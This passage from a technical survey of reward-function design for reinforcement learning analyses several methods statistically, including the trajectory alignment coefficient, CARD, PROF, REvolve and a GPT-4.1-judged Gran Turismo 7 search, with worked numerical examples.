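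Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, a manageable number for a person. Muslimani and colleagues tested how well such a small sample works by scoring 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and comparing the resulting rankings with the ranking from 1,200 trajectories. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. A correlation of 0.83 means about one in twelve pairs of reward functions is ranked in the opposite order. The sample must also be varied, since trajectories from one part of the environment can't reveal a fault elsewhere. The study's 12 trajectories came from partly trained agents, four each with low, medium and high fitness.

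### Turning the coefficient into a training objective

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, replaced the fitness measure with a human judge. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match the researcher's preferences. All eleven could see the returns that their current weights gave to the two trajectories in each of 15 pairs. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

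Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when the designer had not ($p = 0.042$). With groups this small, one person can change the result. The control group's mean of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 are consistent with one participant whose reward almost always worked and four whose rewards almost never did. The comparison is still a demanding test of the coefficient, because it only counted the correctly ordered pairs, which the control group could have done themselves.

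Participants with the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues went on to automate the search. The coefficient itself can't guide gradient-based training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order and the coefficient unchanged. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is a smooth approximation:

$$\tilde\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\, y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\right]$$

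Here $G$ is the return under the reward function being trained, and $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_1$ and −1 if it prefers $\tau_2$. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, more steeply for larger $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, each pair counts only as right or wrong, and the formula becomes the original coefficient. Training minimises $1 - \tilde\sigma$.

The usual alternative is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, with the returns as scores, by minimising a cross-entropy loss. The two methods differ most on pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong. If the preferred trajectory's return is 5 lower than the other's, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the difference in returns has magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. For Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$, the magnitude is about 0.0002, so such pairs have almost no effect on training. This helps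 if the verdict was a mistake or depended on something the reward function can't express, but it hurts if the verdict was right and the reward function started out badly wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that a certain amount of random error in the verdicts doesn't change which reward function is optimal. The proof is for the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, where the objective is flat almost everywhere and gradients are useless, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find that optimum.

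Soft-TAC's gains over cross-entropy were uneven. On Lunar Lander, policies trained on learned rewards landed 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that chance could easily explain. Policies trained on the environment's own reward landed 100% of the time. On two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC was slightly ahead on one and ahead by a nearly statistically significant margin on the other. Both methods fell far short of the true reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they reached returns of about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for the true reward.

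The clearest gain was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences came from lap times and training adjusted only the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight from its default of 1.0 to 7.0. Cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5 because the pairs it could not fit pushed the weight in the opposite direction from the pairs it ranked correctly. The best laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 276.0 with the default reward and 277.7 with cross-entropy.

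### CARD: successes should outscore failures

The coefficient needs a judge to compare trajectories. On many robot tasks, the environment already reports whether a run succeeded, which gives a crude set of preferences without a separate judge. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) built CARD on this idea in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. GPT-4 writes one reward function, then CARD trains a policy on it and keeps the successful and failed trajectories. When GPT-4 revises the reward function, CARD runs the new version on the stored trajectories before any further training.

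The strict version of the check requires every successful trajectory to score higher than every failed one. In practice, CARD requires the right order in at least 80% of cases. If the new reward passes, the system trains a policy on it. If not, the system skips training and reports to the language model how often successes outscored failures, along with details of two example trajectories.

CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the total. Many environments end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs last longer and can collect more reward. But averaging can hide a fault in the reward function. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for every step near the goal and 10 for finishing. A run that succeeds after 20 steps collects 20, or 1 per step. A run that hovers near the goal for 100 steps and never finishes collects 50, or 0.5 per step. The reward function passes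 CARD's check, yet an agent that maximises its return will learn to hover. Discounting at 0.99 per step doesn't change that. The trajectory alignment coefficient uses returns and would count this pair as discordant.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Its policies did better than policies trained on rewards written by human experts on three tasks and about as well on seven. CARD used about 14,000 language-model tokens per task, while Eureka used about 663,000.

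Most of that saving comes from CARD querying the model three times per task, compared with 96 for Eureka, rather than from the check. The check also has only one chance to skip a training run, because CARD revises the reward only twice and must train on the first reward to produce trajectories and on the last to produce the final policy. The check may contribute more through the feedback it gives the model. On a task where the robot had to unlock a door, the first revision did not change the success rate. The model then received feedback that successes should outscore failures and added a reward of 10 for completing the task, after which the success rate rose sharply. In tests on three tasks, removing this feedback worsened the results, as did removing either of the other two kinds of feedback that CARD gives.

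### PROF: nothing should outscore the expert

CARD still has to run the environment. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a setting where this is impossible and the designer has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories of unknown quality and one expert trajectory. A language model writes five candidate reward functions, and PROF scores each by how rarely it gives another trajectory a higher reward than the expert one.

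The comparison uses two groups of trajectories. The first contains the $N$ recorded ones. The second contains $H$ copies of the expert trajectory with small random changes to every observation and action except at the last step, where a change might turn a success into a failure. The dominance score is the average of two shares:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\#\{\text{recorded trajectories with return} \le \lambda\}}{N} + \frac{\#\{\text{noisy copies with return} < \lambda\}}{H}\right)$$

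The threshold $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a 1% tolerance, because other trajectories in the data may be equally good. If 180 of 200 recorded trajectories and 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies stay below the threshold, the score is $(0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925$.

The tolerance allows a useless reward function to get a perfect dominance score of 1. Suppose a function gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. If all trajectories are equally long, they all have the same return, which is below the expert's return plus 1%. A language model is unlikely to write this function, but the example shows that the dominance score tests whether any trajectory beats the expert, not whether the reward function distinguishes good behaviour from bad. The alignment coefficient would be undefined for this function, which at least signals a problem.

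After scoring the candidates, PROF shows the language model the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The model explains why the first is better, suggests improvements and writes five new versions. The scoring formula has already determined which candidate is better, so the model does not make the pairwise comparison itself.

On nine datasets recorded from simulated walking and running robots, policies trained on PROF's rewards had a total normalised score of 724.8. The best competing method that also started from one expert trajectory scored 713.3, and the same learning algorithm with the true rewards scored 692.4. On six maze datasets, the totals were 409.4, 400.8 and 378.0, respectively. Sun and colleagues repeated the policy training with five random seeds but ran the search for reward functions only once per task, so the results don't show how much the scores depend on a lucky set of candidates.

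The policies were best after one round of revision on the walking and running tasks and after two on the mazes, and further rounds eventually made them worse. PROF keeps every candidate it has written and picks the one with the highest dominance score, so the winner's score cannot fall between rounds. Since the policies got worse while the score did not, a higher score no longer reliably meant a better candidate among those that were already good.

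### Reading two reward programs

In CARD and PROF, the language model writes the reward code and a formula scores it. An even simpler method would be to show a model two reward programs and ask which will train the better policy. The user study suggests that this is hard for people, who were right 65% of the time even though the programs were only four numbers long and one of them usually failed completely.

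Language models are good at the related task of judging which of two programs better solves a problem. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to do this. It reads the problem and both programs, reasons in writing and names the better one, but it can't run the code. With four candidates per problem, it judges all six pairs, and the candidate with the most wins is the final choice. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, then show whether the choice was correct.

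On 131 recent problems, JURIST chose a working program 84.7% of the time, against 76.0% for random choice. The gap looks small because the choice could not affect the result on most problems. All four candidates worked on 63.4% of the problems, and none worked on another 13%. On the remaining problems, about 31 of them, JURIST picked a working program 90.2% of the time, against 53.2% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, scored 86.3% overall under the same voting procedure, or two more problems than JURIST. Its judging cost at least 270 times as much as JURIST's 23 cents.

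So language models can often tell from the text alone whether a program does what its specification asks. They should also be able to spot some faults in reward code, such as a penalty with the wrong sign or a missing term that the task description calls for. Predicting which reward will train the better policy is harder. A careful reader can in principle check a program against its problem statement by tracing the code on a few inputs, but the effect of a reward function also depends on the physics of the environment, the learning algorithm and the length of training. To compare the two four-number rewards above, a reader would have had to foresee that an agent trained on one of them would settle for going without food.

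Training a specialised judge of reward code would also take a lot of compute. Qin and colleagues got their training labels by running unit tests, which takes seconds. Labelling a pair of reward functions requires at least one training run for each, and preferably several. Searches like Eureka produce such results as a by-product, so the data could build up over time. But in the JURIST experiments, a judge trained on older, easier problems needed careful adjustment before it did well on new, harder ones, and a judge of reward code would probably have the same difficulty with new tasks.

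### Does a better ranking lead to a better policy?

All the methods above assume that a reward function which ranks behaviour correctly will train a good policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for language models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Reinforcement learning for these models often uses a reward model, a neural network that scores answers as a proxy for human preferences. The standard measure of its quality is ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which it gives the preferred answer the highest score.

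Shang and colleagues used each of 13 reward models to train four small language models. They used another reward model, which they kept out of the training, as the true reward. They checked whether the reward models with higher ranking accuracy had led to larger gains in true reward. The rank correlation was below 0.4 for all four language models and negative in some cases. For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the more accurate of two reward models trains the better policy about 64% of the time.

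Their explanation starts from how the training works. In a simplified model with one question and a fixed set of answers, each answer $y$ has a score that determines its probability $\pi(y)$, and training changes that score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $V$ is the average reward under the current policy. An answer gains ground if it is better than average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

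Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of $0.01 \cdot 1.62 \approx 0.016$, and the mediocre answer's score rises at $0.20 \cdot 1.42 \approx 0.28$, about 17 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer has become even rarer, and progress almost stops.

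A faulty reward function might also give the mediocre answer −1. Its ranking is worse because it no longer separates mediocre from bad, but the best answer is now the only one above average, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment is a similar case.

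The same mechanism can make partial credit harmful. In another experiment, a language model had to follow two rules in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When it earned half a point for each rule, it sometimes learned only the rule it already followed more often, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. Rewarding only full success works if the model occasionally gets everything right by chance, which a robot with a sparse reward usually fails to do.

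Shang and colleagues also tried a measure that ignores a ranking error if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the policy's average, because training will not push the policy toward that answer. This measure usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy, but it too stayed below 0.4. It also has to be recalculated for every policy, so it does not describe the reward function alone.

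These results concern text, and the theory treats each answer as a single action, so they don't transfer directly to reward programs for robots, where an episode has hundreds of steps. But they agree with BIRD's finding about closeness to the reference reward. The practitioners who used the alignment coefficient were right 93% of the time, but they mostly had to tell a working reward from a failed one. The ranking tests in this section are therefore safer for discarding candidates than for choosing a winner. The Gran Turismo system from the first section uses the coefficient this way, to filter candidates before training.

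### Predicting the trained policy

A ranking test can't detect problems that arise only during learning. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) instead predicted the trained policy itself, without a judge or new training. Their method applies when the same starting model has already been trained separately with reinforcement learning several times, each time with a different reward.

Training on a reward usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ideal policy then gives each answer its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, an answer's new probability before rescaling is therefore its reference probability times the factor by which each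 old reward changed it, raised to the power of that reward's weight. Say an answer has a probability of 10% under the reference policy, 40% after training for helpfulness and 10% after training for brevity. For a reward that gives each a weight of 1/2, the predicted probability is $10\% \cdot 4^{1/2} \cdot 1^{1/2} = 20\%$ before rescaling.

PoEM finds the weights for a new reward by scoring a small sample of answers with that reward and fitting the scores to the old policies' changes in probability. The new reward doesn't have to be an exact combination of the old ones. A coverage score measures how well the fit predicts rewards on held-out answers, which indicates whether to trust the prediction.

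When the new reward combined old ones, the predicted policies recovered most of the gain in reward that training achieved. For rewards outside the set, Hamidieh and colleagues made 50 predictions. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed, as did 15 of the other 27.

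Someone choosing between two rewards could use this method to preview both policies and compare their behaviour, which would also reveal effects that the rewards don't measure. The language-model experiments used models with only 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, and Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts unintended behaviour. The method also needs a capable reference policy and a stock of policies trained from it, and a robot controller that starts from random weights has neither.

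## Gran Turismo 7: a model takes over comparisons from people

Tests run before training are better at discarding bad reward functions than at picking the best one. If there is also no usable fitness measure, the most direct way to choose is to train a policy on each candidate and have people watch and compare the results. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) built a search on this idea. The Gran Turismo system, published a year later, kept the comparisons but had a model do most of the watching.

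### REvolve: people decide which rewards survive

Hazra and colleagues use three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, making a humanoid robot run, and opening a door with a robot hand. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and the system trains a policy on each. Ten evaluators then judge 20 pairs of videos each. Each video shows 30 to 40 seconds of one policy's behaviour, and the evaluator picks the better video or declares a tie. Evaluators also tick boxes for which aspects of the behaviour are good and which need work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback as text.

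After the first generation, GPT-4 makes each new reward function by changing one component of an existing one or by combining components from two. The system rates each reward function from the evaluators' verdicts, and those with higher ratings are more likely to be chosen for this. It also divides the population into 13 groups that occasionally exchange members. A new reward function joins its group only if its rating is at least the group's average. REvolve can therefore build on a reward function that came second or third, while Eureka builds only on the best one from each round.

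The ratings use the Elo system, which was developed for chess. Every candidate starts at 1500. If A and B have ratings $e_A$ and $e_B$, A's expected score against B is

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes to

$$e_A + 32\,(f - p_A)$$

where $f$ is 1 if A won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A lost. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

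Suppose A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1500. A's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$. If A loses, its rating falls by $32 \cdot 0.64 \approx 20.5$ to 1579.5, and B's rises to 1520.5. If A wins, it gains only 11.5 points, because it was already expected to win.

Elo's expected score follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of Bradley–Terry score. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, while Elo adjusts the ratings after each verdict and doesn't use that verdict again. Elo avoids the infinite scores of a plain Bradley–Terry fit because no single comparison can move a rating by more than 32 points.

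It also makes the order of the verdicts matter. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, A wins their first comparison and B wins the second. After the first, A has 1516 and B has 1484. B then gains about 17.5 points because its win is a mild upset, so it finishes 3 points ahead although each has won once. Giving more weight to recent results makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but a trained policy stays the same, so here the effect is only noise.

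For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators to compare the best policy from each method. The "automatic" versions of REvolve and Eureka used a hand-written fitness measure and training statistics. The other versions used human comparisons and comments.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
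| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve had the highest rating of any automated method on all three tasks. It also scored highest on the hand-written fitness measures, which the version with human feedback never used in its search. The gaps are moderate, since REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka with human feedback on driving corresponds to an expected score of 61%, and its 29-point lead on the humanoid to 54%. Hazra and colleagues ran only two searches per task because training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. REvolve was also the strongest overall of six published methods in the matched tests of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

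REvolve with human feedback had a higher rating than the automatic version on every task, by 46 to 72 points, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of people's comparisons from that of their comments. People had to make 1,400 comparisons per search. Watching both videos in every pair, one after the other, would take 23 to 31 hours at 30 to 40 seconds a video.

### One round of the Gran Turismo system

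Ma and colleagues (a different team from Eureka's) had a model make the comparisons and asked a person only to comment on the winner. They wanted an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that could compete with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. The request was deliberately vague: win races, obey standard motorsport rules and show good sportsmanship.

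Each round has five steps.

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. It receives the names, types and descriptions of the game's variables, but no code for the physics. Each reward function is a weighted sum of components, and the model chooses the weights.
2. The alignment filter keeps five of the ten. It computes the trajectory alignment coefficient of each, using the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds.
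3. The system trains one agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores. The agent with the highest score wins.
5. A person, in these experiments one of the researchers, watches the winner and comments on it in writing. The comments go into the next prompt, along with the winning reward code and a record of how its components changed during training.

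A search consists of four rounds, in which agents train for 300 epochs, a fifth of the usual length. Full training takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so it is reserved for the reward function that wins the last round. The shorter training makes the search practical, but the judge compares agents that have probably not finished learning, so its ranking may not hold after full training.

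A four-lap race takes 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge receives only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. The system cuts this excerpt into 15-second clips at ten frames per second and adds the game's data for each frame. For each 15-second stretch, GPT-4.1 receives one clip from each agent, describes what both agents do and compares them. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no option to declare a tie. For a three-minute excerpt, comparing one pair takes 13 model calls, 12 for the descriptions and one for the verdict, and a round takes 130.

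Ma and colleagues found it important to show the two clips together. A description of a clip may contain errors, but the verdict depends only on which agent did better, so an error that affects both descriptions equally does little harm. However, faults that appear only late in a race can't affect the verdict.

### Results over ten runs

Ma and colleagues compared the full system with two variants, running each ten times. The single-candidate baseline writes one reward function per round and trains on it, so it needs no filter or judge. A person still comments on each agent. The other variant keeps the filter and the judge but replaces the person's comments with a model's description of the winner.

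In the evaluation, each final agent started last in races against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. An agent was considered valid if it spent no more time in contact with other cars, and no more time off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Any race that broke these limits counted as a last-place finish.

| | Full system | Single candidate | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
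| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's distance to the leading car (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 |

GT Sophy's distance was 318 metres, while a human player with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549 metres. The table's last row favours the automated systems because it reports the best of ten runs for each. The limits for valid agents also favour GT Sophy, which meets them by definition.

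The full system can thus produce agents as good as GT Sophy, which took experts a long time to design, though it beat GT Sophy in only three of ten runs. It is harder to say how much the judge contributed. As Ma and colleagues point out, if the judge chose at random, the system would be equivalent to writing a single reward function per round. The single-candidate baseline therefore roughly shows how the system would perform if the filter and judge were both useless. The difference between the two columns measures the combined value of the filter and the judge.

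That difference is too small to be convincing. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least as large as 10 against 8 would occur 47% of the time if the two systems were equally good, and one at least as large as 3 against 1 would occur 58% of the time. The judge might help a lot or hardly at all. The full system also trained five times as many agents, so someone with a fixed compute budget would need to see it compared with five single-candidate runs. Comparing it with a run that trains five agents but picks the winner at random would isolate the judge's effect.

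The effect of removing human feedback is much clearer. A gap as large as 10 against 3 would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. The judge still chose the best of five agents in every round, but most of the final agents broke the limits on collisions and leaving the track. This is probably partly because one agent wins even if all five drive into other cars, and its reward function becomes the starting point for the next round. A person watching the winner can say that its driving is unacceptable.

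The model's description couldn't do the same because its prompt told it to remain objective and give no opinion on whether the behaviour was good or bad. The experiment therefore compares a person's criticism with a model's neutral summary, and doesn't show whether a model allowed to criticise would have done better.

Ma and colleagues also used the system for two tasks that nobody had tried with reinforcement learning in this game: racing in reverse, and drifting as much as possible during a normal race. The people who watched judged that one run was enough to produce each behaviour. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the agents do either task as well as possible.

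### How often the judge agrees with people

The agreement rates are more direct evidence about the judge. Ma and colleagues picked ten rounds at random from the full system's runs. Each round had five agents, which gives ten pairs per round and 100 in total. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs from video, without knowing which reward function had trained which agent. At least two people judged each pair.

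| Who was compared with the human judges | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Other people | 78.5% |
| Model with trajectory data and video | 74.1% |
| Model with trajectory data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

With so few pairs, each rate has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 percentage points, so the video may have added nothing to the trajectory data. The trajectory data clearly mattered, because the model did much worse with video alone, which was all that people had. This supports the advice in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* to give a model the relevant measurements, such as speed, when success depends on them. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may interpret video better.

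Ma and colleagues suggest that the 78.5% is an upper limit for the model. It need not be, because two people can disagree when only one of them has made a mistake. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, in the sense of the one most people would give, and that each person finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two people then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.785$$

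This gives $q \approx 0.88$. A judge that was always right would agree with a single person 88% of the time, well above 78.5%. The same reasoning gives the model's accuracy $m$. The model agrees with a person when both are right or both are wrong, so $0.88\,m + 0.12\,(1-m) = 0.741$ and $m \approx 0.82$. For the model with video only, $m$ is about 0.67.

These figures are based on the assumptions that all pairs are equally hard and that the model's mistakes are independent of people's. Neither is likely to be quite true. Still, the calculation shows that some of the disagreements are the person's mistakes, so 74% agreement with individual people doesn't mean that the model is wrong in 26% of cases.

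### From single verdicts to a winner

The search uses the verdicts together to pick one agent out of five, so the important question is how often it picks the best one.

Suppose that every verdict is right with probability 0.74 and that errors are independent. The best of the five agents has to face the other four, and the probability that it wins all four comparisons is

$$0.74^4 \approx 0.30$$

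A judge that is right about three times in four therefore gives the best agent a perfect record less than a third of the time. A human judge with an accuracy of 0.785 would do so only 38% of the time.

But the best agent can be selected without a perfect record, as long as it has more wins than any other agent, and three wins are often enough. Since the judge compares every pair once, the Bradley–Terry scores rank the agents in the same order as their number of wins. Adding up the probabilities of every set of ten verdicts that puts the best agent first, with ties for first place broken at random, gives it a 51% chance of selection, compared with 20% if the choice were random.

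The real figure could be higher for several reasons. One is the human error discussed above. If the model's accuracy is 0.82 instead of 0.74, the chance of four wins rises from 30% to 45%.

The 74% rate is also an average over easier and harder pairs, and the judge is probably more reliable when one agent is much better. Suppose its accuracy is 60% for agents next to each other in the true ranking, 76% for agents two places apart, 90% for three places and 95% for four. The average over the ten pairs is still 74%, but the best agent now wins all four of its comparisons with probability $0.60 \cdot 0.76 \cdot 0.90 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.39$. The most likely mistake is then to pick the second-best agent, which matters little to the search if the two are nearly equal.

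The judge's errors may also be linked. If it tends to overlook one agent's collisions, it will do so in all four of that agent's comparisons. When that agent is the best one, linked errors make winning all four and losing all four both more likely than independent errors would. Linked errors are more dangerous when they favour a bad agent, because a reckless driver whose collisions the judge never notices could win every comparison without the verdicts looking inconsistent.

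Ma and colleagues compared the model's selections with the human rankings and found that the model tended to select agents that people also favoured. This is evidence that selection works better than one might infer from the 30%. But the comparison covered only the half-trained agents, while the evaluation at the end of a run covers fully trained ones.

Collecting more verdicts is a simple way to improve selection. If the judge gave three independent verdicts on each pair and the majority decided, accuracy would rise from 74% to 83%, and the best agent would win all four comparisons 48% of the time. Showing the same model the same clips three times would not achieve this, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

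*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan et al., 2026) addresses this in a similar system that ranks robot policies instead of reward functions. It repeats each comparison with videos of different attempts at the same task from the same starting position. A vision-language model describes each video, focusing on smoothness, progress and control of contact, and then chooses between the two descriptions. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a ranking. The system also assigns the two videos to positions A and B at random, so that any tendency to prefer whichever comes first (an order effect) adds noise but doesn't consistently favour one policy. The Gran Turismo system collects only one verdict per pair, from one excerpt of each agent's driving, so an unlucky excerpt or an order effect can decide a comparison.

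### Why the filter probably did little

Each round also adds ten verdicts from the judge to a store, which the alignment filter uses to choose which five of the next ten reward functions to train on. Like CARD, the filter compares average reward per step instead of total reward. In principle, this halves the amount of training while the search still considers ten reward functions per round.

Ma and colleagues tested the filter with all 400 verdicts from the full system's ten runs. They drew random samples of different sizes, computed each reward function's coefficient on the sample, and predicted that the reward function with the higher coefficient would train the agent that the judge preferred. The predictions were well above chance only when the sample had about 100 verdicts or more.

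A run collects 40 verdicts, but the last ten arrive after the filter has run for the last time, so the filter had 0, 10, 20 and 30 verdicts in the four rounds. In the first round, it therefore discarded reward functions arbitrarily. The ten verdicts available in the second round covered only five trajectories. If a reward function agrees with the judge on 75% of pairs in the long run, its agreement rate on ten independent pairs has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is enough to hide most differences between candidates. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error is 4 points.

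The threshold of 100 may even be optimistic, because the coefficient was tested on all 400 verdicts, including those in the sample used to calculate it. Each agent was trained on its own reward function, so that function will usually rate the agent's trajectory above its opponent's. If the sample includes a verdict that prefers agent A to agent B, A's function will usually agree with it and B's will usually disagree. The verdict then raises A's coefficient and lowers B's, which makes the prediction for this same pair more likely to be right. In a real run, the filter can't benefit from this, because no agents have been trained on the new reward functions yet.

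Muslimani and colleagues needed only 12 trajectories, but they had error-free verdicts and reward functions of widely varying quality. In Gran Turismo, the verdicts were noisy and the candidates were similar. Ma and colleagues examined 200 of the generated reward functions. All of them rewarded progress along the track and penalised collisions and leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving. One of the few ways they often differed was in whether they rewarded clean overtaking, which 59% did.

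Most of the remaining variation was in the weights. Ma and colleagues took the best reward function from all the runs and adjusted the weights of the others to match it as closely as possible. The rewards from the adjusted functions were almost perfectly correlated with those from the best one. The model had usually found the right components, and the search was mainly choosing between different ways of weighting them. Two candidates that differ mainly in their weights can train agents that drive differently, even if they rank most recorded trajectories the same way and the filter therefore has little basis for choosing between them.

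Since the weights seemed to be the problem, Ma and colleagues took two runs that had ended badly, adjusted the weights of each run's final reward function to match the best one, and trained new agents. In one run, the agents improved. In the other, they finished in better places but collided with other cars more often, and they did worse than the agents trained on the best reward function, even though the two reward functions now gave almost perfectly correlated rewards on the recorded laps. Closeness to GT Sophy's own reward function was also a poor predictor of results. Its correlation with the agents' final placing was only −0.18, meaning that agents trained on closer reward functions tended to place slightly better.

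## Adjusting a reward function to fit a model's noisy rankings

In Gran Turismo, GPT-4o usually wrote the right reward components but often weighted them badly. Choosing among finished reward functions is a slow way to fix this, because the search finds good weights only if the model happens to write them. A system can instead use a judge's comparisons to set the weights. Soft-TAC did this with human preferences, while other systems use a model's own rankings. Those rankings contain mistakes, so how well this works depends heavily on how a wrong ranking changes the reward.

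### Self-alignment

Language models are poor at picking numbers. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) cites a model that set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 metres and, when asked why, called the value arbitrary. Models are better at reading descriptions of several runs and telling which robot got further. The paper's self-alignment method uses GPT-4 both to pick numbers and to compare runs, but relies on it mainly for the comparisons.

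1. GPT-4 receives a list of the available measurements and a short description of the task. It breaks the task into stages and writes a reward function whose weights are open parameters with starting values. For opening a drawer it wrote seven weights and set six of them to 1.
2. The robot trains on this reward for a while: 10,000 steps on some tasks, 100 epochs on others.
3. The system collects five runs of the current policy. If the learning algorithm keeps a store of earlier experience, it adds five runs from there, spread evenly over the range of rewards.
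4. GPT-4 reads the measurements from the last step of each run, works out which stage each run reached and ranks them. Later stages come first, and within a stage the runs that made more progress come first.
5. The current reward function ranks the same runs. Every pair that the two rankings order differently goes into a dataset, with GPT-4's order as the correct one. The system adds an equal number of pairs on which the rankings agree, so that fixing one fault doesn't undo what already works.
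6. The system looks for weights that fit the dataset better, and training continues with those.

Ten runs contain 45 pairs, so one ranking yields 45 comparisons, and comparisons taken from a single ranking can't form a cycle.

Step 6 uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the total reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ of a run under weights $\theta$ as its score:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_\theta(\tau_i) - R_\theta(\tau_j))}}$$

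The constant $\beta$ describes how closely the judge's verdicts follow the reward. At zero, the judge is equally likely to prefer either run, and at very large values it almost always prefers the run with the higher reward. Zeng and colleagues set it to 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the verdicts is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the verdicts under those weights. The prior is flat within a fixed range, so the most probable weights are those in the range that make GPT-4's verdicts most likely.

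Suppose a drawer reward gives $w_c$ for touching the handle plus $w_p$ times the fraction by which the drawer is open, and only the last step of each run counts. In run A, the gripper rests on the handle of a closed drawer. In run B, it has pulled the drawer 40% open and lost its grip. With both weights at 1, the reward is 1 for A and 0.4 for B. GPT-4 ranks B higher, but the formula gives that ranking a probability of only $1/(1 + e^{0.54}) \approx 0.37$. Increasing $w_p$ to 4 raises B's reward to 1.6 and the probability of that ranking to 0.63.

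Zeng and colleagues saw this fault in their simulated cabinet tasks. The policy learned to hold the handle, because clumsy pulling broke contact and reduced the reward. GPT-4 kept giving higher ranks to runs with more pulling, so the updates raised the weight on pulling.

The reward code can take any form, so there is no general formula for the best weights. The system instead searches for them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes small random changes to the weights. The algorithm keeps every change that makes the verdicts more probable and sometimes keeps one that makes them less probable. The system runs this search at four distances from the current weights and takes the result that removes the most disagreements, or the nearest of these if several tie. If no result removes any, the weights stay as they are.

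### What happens to GPT-4's mistakes

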